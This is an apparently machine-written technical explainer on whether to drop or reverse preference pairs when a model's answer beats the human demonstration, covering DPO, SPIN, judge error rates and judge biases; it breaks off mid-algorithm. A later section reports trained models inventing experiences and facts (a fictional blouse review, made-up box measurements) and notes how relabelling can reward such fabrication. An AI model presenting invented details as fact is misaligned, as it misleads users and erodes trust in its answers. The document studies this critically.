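# Dropping or Reversing Preference Pairs When a Model's Answer Beats the Human Demonstration

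## How a demonstration becomes the preferred answer, and when that label is wrong

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples until it answers questions and follows instructions. Many of these examples are demonstrations, which are answers to training prompts, usually written by people, for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest use of demonstrations, raises the probability that the model assigns to each one.

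Other methods train on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, with the better answer labelled chosen and the worse one rejected. Normally someone has to read both answers to label them, but a developer can skip this step by assuming the demonstration is better. The model being trained answers the same prompt, and the developer labels the demonstration as chosen and this model sample as rejected. The assumption does little harm while the model is clearly worse than its demonstrations. As the model improves, some of its answers become better than the demonstrations, and the labels on those pairs are wrong.

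Several procedures are meant to correct such labels. Before training, a judge scores or compares the two answers. If the model sample beats the demonstration (a model win), the procedure drops the pair or marks the model sample as the chosen answer. The judge can be a person, a task metric such as the share of tests a program passes, a second language model with a grading prompt, or a reward model (a model trained on preference data to give answers numerical scores). Judges make mistakes, so a judged model win may be wrong.

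### The DPO loss

Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 73%.

The older route fits a reward model to human comparisons and then trains the language model by reinforcement learning towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both stages with one loss. They began from the known solution of the penalised problem: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and renormalises, where $\beta$ sets the strength of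 the penalty. Solving this for the score gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

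Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model. The term $\hat r(x,y)$ is the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under the reference. The loss is small when the chosen answer's implicit reward is much larger than the rejected one's.

The gradient for one pair is

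$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. The factor in front of the bracket is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is large when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected answer than for the chosen one.

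*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a demonstration paired with a model sample. The prompt asks for the most popular form of transport among commuters in Southampton. The demonstration gives buses as the historical answer, with a caveat that it lacks current data. The model sample gives exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which are probably invented. At the first training step, the model and its reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the pair's weight is 0.5. The update raises the probability of the cautious answer and lowers the probability of the one with percentages.

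Now suppose, with made-up numbers, that the demonstration's log-probability has risen from −40 to −38 and the sample's has fallen from −30 to −34. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.4, and the weight has shrunk to $\sigma(-0.6)$, about 0.35. The pair now has less effect on the update because the demonstration already has the higher implicit reward, as the label says it should. Yet the sample is still more likely than the demonstration. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, observed the same mismatch in real runs, where demonstrations had the higher implicit reward and the lower log-likelihood.

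The preferred answer can still become less probable during training, because the loss depends only on a difference and improves as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can do harm. In its experiments, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with refusals as the preferred answers to unsafe prompts cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The gradient from one pair gives only the direction in which that pair pushes the probability, and the final value also depends on the rest of the training set.

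### SPIN, step by step

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the method that Chen and colleagues introduced, needs only prompts and demonstrations. It starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and one iteration runs as follows:

1. The current model $\pi_k$ writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt in the training set.
2. Each prompt becomes a preference pair, with the demonstration $y$ as chosen and the model sample $y'$ as rejected.
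3. A copy of the model trains on these pairs, with $\pi_k$ frozen as the reference.
4. The trained copy becomes $\pi_{k+1}$ and writes the answers for the next iteration.

The loss for a pair is

$$\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_k(y|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_k(y'|x)}\right)$$

where $\ell$ can be any suitable convex, decreasing function. With the logistic function $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which the experiments used, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in the place of $\beta$.

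SPIN differs from DPO mainly in where the label comes from. In the standard DPO pipeline, the model writes both answers and a person compares them. SPIN labels each answer by its origin, without any comparison. The code that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) released stores the two answers in each pair as "real" and "generated", and its data format has no field for a score.

### Why the demonstrations are the target, and the ceiling

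Chen and colleagues proved that, if the model can represent the distribution of the demonstrations, SPIN stops changing the model when, and only when, the model matches that distribution. One half of the proof, that SPIN stops at a match, is short. Suppose the model already writes each answer as often as it appears in the demonstration set. The demonstration and the model's sample are then two draws from the same distribution, so a pair that raises the probability of answer A and lowers that of answer B is as likely as the reverse pair. Their effects cancel, and the model already has the lowest possible loss.

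For the logistic loss they also derived where one complete iteration would lead:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_k(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_k(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

This formula does not account for the quality of the answers. Suppose that, for some kind of prompt, 80% of the demonstrations are needless refusals, but the model refuses only 30% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, the next model refuses 80% of the time. With $\lambda=2$, which takes a smaller step, it refuses about 57% of the time. SPIN is working as designed here, but it makes the model worse because the model was already better than its data.

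Later papers interpret the method in the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, derive SPIN as a form of imitation learning that minimises a statistical distance between the model and whoever produced the demonstrations, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes its result as a "demonstration-level policy". Chen and colleagues themselves recognised the consequence, writing that a fixed target distribution generated by humans "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model. They suggested a target that changes during training as a way past it.

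If SPIN fully succeeds, demonstrations and model samples are interchangeable. By symmetry, the model's sample is then the better answer in half of all pairs that aren't ties, and labeling the demonstration as preferred is wrong in those pairs. Unless the model overtakes its data, the share of false labels is highest when SPIN reaches this goal. This doesn't harm an imitation method, because the false and true labels balance out, but it is a problem if the developer wants better answers than the demonstrations contain. Removing or swapping the false labels breaks the balance, so the remaining training signal pushes the model towards answers that the judge scores higher.

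### The results of early 2024

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on only one model, zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. They drew 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k, the same dataset used for that model's supervised fine-tuning. From the second iteration on, they added the previous iteration's pairs, for a total of 100,000. Iterations are numbered from 0. The average in the table covers six benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (resistance to common falsehoods) and MMLU (knowledge across many subjects). MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation, scored on a ten-point scale.

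| Model | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| Iteration 0 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| Iteration 1 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| Iteration 2 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| Iteration 3 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | not reported |

One more pass of supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset lowered the average to 57.23, so the gain came from contrasting the demonstrations with the model's own samples, not from more training on the demonstrations. A related model, trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had rated, scored 61.31.

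The gains shrink from 2.66 points to 0.19, and Chen and colleagues read this as the approach to a limit. That may be right, but the settings changed as well: they cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two iterations and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5.0 for the last one, and both changes make the model move less. The flattening is therefore weak evidence that the model had reached the quality of its data. (Other groups have since found SPIN unstable over repeated iterations.)

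### What a false label does

*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair from UltraChat in which the demonstration is clearly worse than the model's answer. The prompt asks for a paraphrase of a sentence about fathers who show off at kickball and never let their children win. The demonstration just repeats the request back as a question, while the model's answer explains what the sentence means, a little stiffly but correctly. SPIN labels the repeated question as chosen, so the update makes the model more likely to echo the request and less likely to do the task.

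The loss does not protect against this. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's likelihood when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the current model implies. SPIN labels the demonstration as the winner of every comparison, so its recorded chance of winning is 100% and the condition always holds, however poor the demonstration is.

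The weight in the gradient makes false labels somewhat more harmful, because it is larger when the implicit reward ranks the two answers in the opposite order to the label, even if the label is wrong. If the implicit reward puts the better answer one point ahead, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.27 and a falsely labelled one has a weight of 0.73, which is 2.7 times as large. At the start of each SPIN iteration all weights are 0.5, because the reference is the current model. The imbalance can grow within an iteration, as the model learns an ordering from the correctly labelled pairs that the false ones contradict.

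The label can also mislead when the two answers are equally good. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which adapts SPIN to spreadsheet formulas, points out that plain SPIN penalises a model for writing A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 when the demonstration has SUM(A1:A5), even though both give the same result. Li and colleagues likewise name demonstrations that are comparable to the model's answer, or partly worse, as a source of misspecified supervision. The share of model answers that equal or beat the demonstration depends on the data and the judge; Yang and colleagues put it at around 30%.

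### Who wrote the "human" answers

Much of this literature uses the word "human" loosely. ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answers in UltraChat, the dataset used to train SPIN and DNPO, a method that builds on it. Yet Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as telling the model's responses from those "generated by humans", and Yang and colleagues, who proposed DNPO, call UltraChat's answers "human-annotated". *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, states that it involves no human queries. Ding and colleagues ran two copies of ChatGPT against each other through OpenAI's interface, one in the role of the user and one writing the replies. People wrote some of the source passages, which come from a web corpus, but not the questions about them or the answers. The SPIN paper also mentions,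 in its description of the experiments, that OpenAI's Turbo interfaces produced the dialogues.

The demonstrations in these experiments are therefore only as good as ChatGPT was in 2023. Their origin also affects which labels look wrong. In two of the three examples that Yang and colleagues print, ChatGPT declines to answer because it is a machine ("I am incapable of purchasing clothes or reviewing them"), while the model sample describes an invented new blouse or childhood visit to a planetarium. A person asked for a clothing review would be unlikely to write that refusal. Whether the invented blouse is the better answer depends on whether the judge rewards doing the task or avoiding fabrication. The share of model wins measured on UltraChat may not carry over to demonstrations that people wrote. It could be too high if the writers were careful experts, who are harder to beat than ChatGPT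 was, or too low if they were hurried annotators, who may be easier to beat.

### Keep, drop, reverse

When a judge scores the model's answer above the demonstration, there are three ways to treat the pair. Keeping it leaves the demonstration as the chosen answer, as SPIN does. Dropping it removes the pair from training. Reversing it makes the model's answer the chosen one and the demonstration the rejected one. Pairs that the demonstration wins keep their label in all three cases.

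Let $\Delta$ be the implicit reward of the demonstration minus that of the model sample. A kept pair contributes $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ to the loss, a dropped pair contributes nothing, and a reversed pair contributes $-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. At the first step of an iteration, the kept and reversed pairs have gradients of equal size and opposite sign, so reversing a pair changes the update twice as much as dropping it. A mistake by the judge therefore also has twice the effect when the pair is reversed, because it adds a false label instead of only removing a correct example.

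The developer drops or reverses a pair only if the model sample's score exceeds the demonstration's by more than a margin $m$.

The developer first measures how often the model's answer is actually better than the demonstration and how often the judge is right about it. If the model rarely wins or the judge is poor, correcting the labels may do more harm than good. The developer uses these measurements to choose between dropping and reversing pairs, then sets the score margin required to do so. The developer also decides when to rescore the pairs, because the scores describe one version of the model and every iteration produces another. Finally, the developer compares the result with a run that kept every label, using a different judge from the one that did the relabelling.

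## Choosing a judge and measuring how often the model wins

A developer can estimate the model's share of wins and the judge's error rates on a few hundred pairs before any training run.

### The audit

1. Draw prompts at random from the training set and record the type of each one (factual question, creative writing, code), because win shares can differ a great deal between types.
2. Generate one answer to each prompt, with the same checkpoint and sampling settings that will later produce the training pairs.
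3. Run the judge on both answers. Nothing in its input should reveal which one is the demonstration.
4. Have people compare the two answers for a random subset of the prompts, in random order and without knowing which answer is whose. Allow ties.
5. Treat the people's verdicts as the truth, and use them to estimate how often the model sample is better and how often the judge is right in each direction.

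In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) ran a human comparison much like step 4, but between two translation models rather than between a model and its demonstrations. Four bilingual speakers each rated a different set of 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6, in random order to hide which model had produced each one. Because no two speakers rated the same pair, the results can't show how often raters would disagree. An audit should give some pairs to two people, since a developer can hardly expect a judge to match people more closely than people match each other.

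The same experiment shows how much the treatment of ties affects win rates. It counted a tie as a win for both models, and 40.3% of the comparisons were ties, so one model "won" 77.8% of the comparisons and the other 62.5%. Their strict win rates were 37.5% and 22.2%. An audit should report strict model wins and ties separately.

Raters also need time and tools. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* reward models rely on human-checked preference data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required the annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code executed before judging it. Annotators could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Without such rules, a rater may well prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

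Hiding the source matters for machine judges too. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), labels naming a supposed author changed the scores that language models gave to a text. Claude's score for a text about chess was 0.77 higher when the label named a rival company's model, while Gemini's score for another text was 0.28 lower under a rival's label. Part of this bias was specific to the document. The part that persisted across documents made up 57% of the total for one judge, 62% for another and 19% for the third. A developer therefore can't measure the effect once and subtract it, but can easily leave the labels out. A careless script could reveal the source by copying SPIN's field names, "real" and "generated", into the judge's prompt.

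### Reward models, prompted judges and task metrics

Running a reward model on every pair takes little compute, and its numerical scores make it easy to require a minimum gap before relabelling. However, reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar text, and developers often train them on comparisons between two model-written answers, so a human demonstration may look unlike anything in the training data. High benchmark scores are only limited evidence that a reward model will judge such text well. Liu and colleagues tested 31 open reward models and found that improving from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, did not consistently improve results on newer tests. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so averaging the scores of several may not remove their shared errors.

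The table gives some of the accuracies reported by Liu and colleagues, who developed the Skywork models. PPE Preference contains real human preferences, PPE Correctness contains answers that are clearly right or wrong, and JudgeBench draws its pairs from difficult evaluation sets.

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 95.1 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |
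| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 93.7 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | Reward model | 85.2 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 86.7 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 84.2 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 64.8 |

The prompted judges here date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better. Still, a judge that scored 95% on RewardBench agreed with people on only 64% of the real preferences, where guessing would give about 50%. A developer with open-ended chat data should expect agreement closer to 64% than to 95%.

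A prompted judge can score each answer separately or compare the two side by side. Yang and colleagues used separate scores in DNPO. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to consider relevance, clarity, accuracy and completeness, and to return a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Separate scoring removes the effect of presentation order and gives a score gap. But the gap may be a single point, and a judge that scores one answer at a time may miss a difference that would be obvious side by side. Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale, leaving no gap between the answers.

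By contrast, side-by-side comparison directs the judge to the differences between the answers, but their order can decide the result. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore showed every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. Larger judges tended to choose the answer shown last and smaller ones the answer shown first, and the problem grew as the two texts became more alike. A verdict can also be misread when the judge surrounds its choice with extra text. To address this, *AI-AI Bias* (2024) used one call in which the model chose freely in prose and a second in which it extracted the number of the chosen text.

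Task metrics are the most reliable judges where they exist. Unit tests can show that the model's program works and the demonstration's doesn't, regardless of style. But tests cover only what someone thought to test, and they produce many ties, because two working programs get the same result even if one is much easier to read. Metrics that measure similarity to a reference, such as BLEU in translation, don't work here because the demonstration is the reference, so it always gets a perfect score and the model can never win. Xu and colleagues therefore used two reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, which score a translation against only the source sentence. Both are neural networks with ten billion parameters, so their errors resemble a reward model's more than a unit test's.

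### The shares that researchers have measured

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare UltraChat's demonstrations with Zephyr-7B's answers at each SPIN iteration. They report that about 30% of the model's answers were as good as the demonstration or better. Elsewhere they describe these answers as "higher quality", and the chart's caption defines a win as a higher score, so it is unclear whether the 30% includes ties. If it does, their method reverses fewer than 30% of pairs, because it reverses a pair only when the model's answer scores strictly higher.

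Zephyr-7B's win rate stayed near 30% across iterations. It would be about 50% if the model matched the human demonstrations, so by this measure Zephyr-7B never caught up. However, this result depends on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and Yang and colleagues report no human check of them.

Models' win rates are much higher in translation. Xu and colleagues compared reference translations from FLORES-200, a professionally translated dataset, with output from GPT-4 and ALMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They used 2,009 sentences per translation direction, with five languages paired with English. The table shows how often each system's translation scored higher than the reference.

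| System and direction | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B, into English | 73.24% | 60.17% |
| GPT-4, into English | 79.43% | 54.25% |
| ALMA-13B, out of English | 42.15% | 35.46% |
| GPT-4, out of English | 49.13% | 38.09% |

Both metrics scored the same translations, so they must differ on at least as many pairs as the gap between their win rates. For translations into English, KIWI-XXL scores the model above the reference and XCOMET doesn't in at least 13% of pairs for ALMA-13B and at least 25% for GPT-4. Unless ties explain the difference, at least one metric is wrong on each of those pairs. The true disagreement is probably larger, because pairs where only XCOMET favors the model shrink the gap. The metrics also differ on which system beats the references more often when translating into English. Because their designs are related, agreement between them would be weaker confirmation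 than it looks.

A win rate also doesn't show how large the wins are. For translation into English, the average XCOMET score is 94.66 for GPT-4, 92.68 for ALMA-13B and 88.82 for the references. GPT-4 beats the references less often than ALMA-13B does on this metric but has a higher average, so its wins must be larger or its losses smaller.

The difference between directions may come partly from the dataset. FLORES-200 began as English text, which translators then put into the other languages. For translation into English, the "reference" is therefore the original sentence, and the metric scores it as a translation of its own translation, so any freedom the translator took lowers its score.

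The example that Xu and colleagues print shows how this could happen. The English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where the CEP is Haiti's electoral council. They fault it for leaving out the council's full name, which the Chinese sentence contains. But the Chinese may have added the name for its readers. ALMA-13B's version supplies the name and has the council selecting Martelly, while in the Chinese he is selected for the council. A judge that rewards completeness could prefer this translation despite the error. (The human ratings in the same paper don't settle how often such cases occur, because they cover no references.)

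### Correcting the judged share

A judge can miss model wins or miss demonstration wins, and average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. Sensitivity, $t$, is the share of true model wins that the judge recognises, and specificity, $s$, is the same share for true demonstration wins. The formulas below need two classes, so the developer either excludes ties or counts them as demonstration wins.

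Suppose the model sample is truly better in 300 of 1,000 pairs, with $t=0.9$ and $s=0.6$. The judge recognises 270 of the 300 model wins. Of the 700 demonstration wins, it gets 40% wrong and awards 280 to the model. It therefore reports 550 model wins, or 55%, and more than half of them are false. In general, if $p$ is the true share of model wins, the judged share is

$$q = pt + (1-p)(1-s)$$

Solving for the true share gives

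$$p = \frac{q+s-1}{t+s-1}$$

With the numbers above, $p=(0.55+0.6-1)/(0.9+0.6-1)=0.15/0.5=0.30$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the same two steps and credits the corrected estimate to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the judged share is too high when the true share is below $(1-s)/(2-s-t)$ and too low when it is above. This threshold is 80% for the judge in the example, so that judge overstates the model's wins in almost any realistic dataset. For a judge with $t=s=0.7$, roughly the level of agreement with real preferences in the table of judges, the threshold is 50%. If the true share is 30%, this second judge reports 42%, and half of the wins it gives the model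 are false.

We can also apply the formula to the DNPO figure, taking 30% as the judged share. If GPT-4o-mini had $t=s=0.8$ on these pairs, the true share would be about 17%. With $t=0.6$ and $s=0.9$, it would be 40%. A specificity of 0.6 is impossible if the judge is better than chance, because the judged share would then be at least 40%. Without $t$ and $s$, we can't tell from the published figure whether 17% or 40% of the labels are false.

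### How many human labels it takes

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of the correction. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar, and humans had labeled 164 of the pairs. The model was right on 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 others (a specificity of 0.968). To get confidence intervals, the study recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for the two error rates. It then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, assuming the error rates were the same throughout.

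Judging which of two answers is better is harder, and the correction becomes less precise as the judge gets worse. If the judge has scored so many pairs that the sampling error in $q$ is negligible, the variance that Lee and colleagues give becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{p^2\,t(1-t)/n_1+(1-p)^2\,s(1-s)/n_0}{(t+s-1)^2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of human-checked pairs that the model and the demonstration truly win. The denominator does the damage. As $t+s$ approaches 1 the judge's verdicts carry no information, and small errors in $t$ and $s$ produce huge errors in $\hat p$.

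With 200 human-checked pairs and the true share and judge from the example, $n_1=60$ and $n_0=140$. The corrected estimate is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of 12 points. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because counting the pairs in which people preferred the model sample, without using the judge, also gives 30% but with a margin of only 6 points.

Lee and colleagues found the same thing with real judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a plain count of the same number of human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. When $t$ and $s$ are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can beat the plain count at any value of $p$. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of answer comparisons,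 so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

A developer who needs only the true share should therefore start from the human count, though the judge can still improve it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends caution with the Rogan–Gladen formula and compares it with PPI++. PPI++ adjusts the human count by a fraction of the difference between the judge's share over all pairs and its share in the checked subset. Suppose people found 30% model wins in the subset, while the judge reported 58% there and 55% overall. The subset probably contained slightly too many model wins, so with a fraction of 0.4, the estimate falls to 28.8%. PPI++ picks the fraction to make the variance small, so a poor judge has little influence.

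The developer still needs $t$ and $s$, because the relabelling will apply the judge to individual pairs. With 200 labels, each is uncertain by about 8 points in the example. Having people check equal numbers of judged model wins and judged demonstration wins shows directly how many of the judged wins are true, but the raw counts give the wrong error rates unless each group is weighted by its real share. Suppose people confirm 49 of 100 judged model wins and find 7 true model wins among 100 judged demonstration wins. The raw counts give $t=0.875$ and $s=0.65$. Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 55% and 45%, gives $t=0.90$ and $s=0.60$.

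A judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler had the same judges mark exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct or incorrect, and measured $t+s-1$ for each model. A value of 0 means the verdicts are uninformative and 1 means they are perfect. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 and 0.53. The values were closer together on mathematics questions. Applying one model's error rates to the other could even produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Every SPIN iteration produces a new model, so error rates measured on the first may not fit the third.

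### Bias towards model-written text

The judge in the worked example has high sensitivity and low specificity, as you would expect from a judge that leans towards model-written text. A judge with the same sum of sensitivity and specificity but no lean, $t=s=0.75$, would report 40% model wins instead of 55%. A lean towards the model can therefore add 15 percentage points to the reported win rate, even if the judge's general quality looks acceptable.

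Fang and colleagues looked for such a bias in summaries. Nine judges with about 1 to 12 billion parameters compared human and model-written summaries of 562 articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum. All the human summaries had between 95 and 105 words, and the models were told to write about 100, which largely rules out length as an explanation. The judges rarely chose the human summary, even when the other came from a model with one billion parameters. They chose the model's summary more often when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. But no people judged these pairs, so the human summaries may simply have been worse. The judges were also small by current standards.

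*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a language model's judgments with people's. Both scored stories by human and machine authors on 11 dimensions of creativity, without being told the source. People found the two sets largely indistinguishable. The only significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the machine-written stories. The language model's scores differed significantly from the people's on all 11 dimensions, and on several, including originality and value, it gave every machine-written story a perfect score. Hiding the source is necessary but not enough, because the text itself can trigger the judge's preference for machine writing. A developer who used this judge on story-writing prompts would find that the model nearly always wins, while the human ratings suggest it wins closer to half the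 time.

Formatting explains part of the problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had people and five language models choose between answers with and without markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the models preferred the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate. The human comparison covers only 30 pairs, so the size of each gap is uncertain. The developer can easily test for this bias by removing the markup from both answers and scoring them again.

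Wording is harder to separate from quality. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models acting as peer reviewers favoured model-written research papers over human ones, although human authors might be expected to have the advantage in expert writing. The model-written papers were shorter, with shorter sentences and paragraphs, so a length penalty would not have removed the preference. They also used longer and more complex words, and their share of distinct words was nearly twice that of the human papers. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers had a language model polish the human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the content.

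The same test works on demonstrations. A developer can have a model rephrase each demonstration without changing its content, then score the rephrased version against the same model sample. If many verdicts flip, they depend on wording. Some flips may be legitimate, since a rephrased answer can be clearer, so a person should look at a few.

The bias doesn't appear everywhere. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared a judge's scores for human-written documents with its scores for versions that a language model had rewritten, and found no shift towards higher scores. The judge was rating relevance to a search query, which rewriting should not change. Style may influence a judge less when the question is narrow and has a fairly definite answer than when it is "which answer is better?"

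Self-preference, a judge's bias towards text from its own model family, needs a different test. A judge may favour its own family because those answers are better. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore subtracts the average win rate that other judges give the same family:

$$\Delta_{\text{self}}(G)=\mathrm{WR}(J_{\text{same}},G)-\mathrm{avg}\big(\mathrm{WR}(J_{\text{others}},G)\big)$$

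Here $G$ is the model that wrote the text, and $\mathrm{WR}$ is its win rate, with a tie counted as half a win. The Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and the Llama judge favoured its own by 2.6, while the Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.8. These effects are small compared with the gaps for markdown and stories, although the tasks differ. Choosing a judge from another family is sensible, but it doesn't correct for a preference that all the judges share, and the formula can't detect one.

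These biases could push the DNPO figure either way. Both answers in each UltraChat pair are machine-written, so a general preference for model text may cancel out. If GPT-4o-mini prefers text from its own model family, it would favour the demonstrations, which ChatGPT wrote. When people write the demonstrations, both biases could favour the model's answers instead.

### The invented blouse

Some disagreements with a judge aren't caused by bias or noise. In one UltraChat pair, the prompt asks about a clothing item "that you recently bought", including its fit, fabric, care instructions and how it compares with the rest of the wardrobe. The demonstration, written by ChatGPT, says that it can neither buy nor review clothes, while Zephyr-7B, after one SPIN iteration, reviews an invented blouse. Yang and colleagues count this as a win for the model because, they say, the demonstration misreads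 what the user wants.

There is a good case for their view. The prompt reads like a writing exercise, and a user who sends it to a chatbot probably wants a sample review. Writing in the first person about things that never happened is normal in fiction and advertising. The demonstration provides nothing usable and is wrong that a language model can't write a review. The blouse review is easily better on relevance and completeness, two of the four criteria in the scoring prompt.

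The case against is that the answer presents the purchase as real without telling the user that the blouse doesn't exist. Someone could post the text on a shop's website, where it would mislead buyers. The demonstration is unhelpful but honest about what the system is. Accuracy is one of the four criteria, but GPT-4o-mini has nothing to check the blouse against, so the invention lowers the answer's score little or not at all. If the developer reverses the pair, training makes the model more likely to invent an experience and less likely to admit that it has none.

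Two answers that Yang and colleagues print from their trained model suggest that this habit can spread. Asked about a creative success of its own, the model describes directing a school musical. In the other case, the prompt contains tasting notes for a wine in a "Stylish Wooden Box" and asks for a description of the box. The trained model gives measurements of 14 by 9 by 4 inches, a hinged lid and a felt lining, none of which appear in the prompt. The SPIN model replies that it doesn't have the details. Yang and colleagues list both as cases where their model does better. The musical can pass as fiction, but the user who asked about the box wanted facts and got made-up ones. (These are selected examples, and the training also included added noise, so they don't prove that relabelling caused the inventions.)

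The scoring prompt doesn't settle which view of the blouse is right. The true share of model wins, $p$, also depends on the standard, since raters who put helpfulness first would report a different value for the same pairs than raters who put honesty first. The developer should therefore choose the standard before anyone rates a pair, and give the same written rule to the human raters and the judge. A rule might accept invented experiences when the prompt clearly asks for fiction and reject them when the reader would take them as fact. Raters should also be able to mark both answers as bad. For the clothing prompt, a sample review labeled as a sample would be better than either answer in this pair.

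## Dropping the pairs the model wins

Dropping a pair removes a doubtful label without replacing it. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) adds this step to a DPO run, in a method called fDPO. The method was designed for ordinary preference data, where a judge has picked the better of two existing answers to a prompt. Pairs of demonstrations and model samples need a slightly different version.

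### The algorithm

fDPO starts with a language model, a set of demonstrations, a set of preference pairs and a maximum number of epochs (passes through the training pairs).

1. Fine-tune the model on the demonstrations.
2. Train a reward model on the preference pairs.
3. At the start of each epoch, have the current model write a new answer to every prompt in the preference set.
4. Score the new answer and the pair's chosen answer with the reward model.
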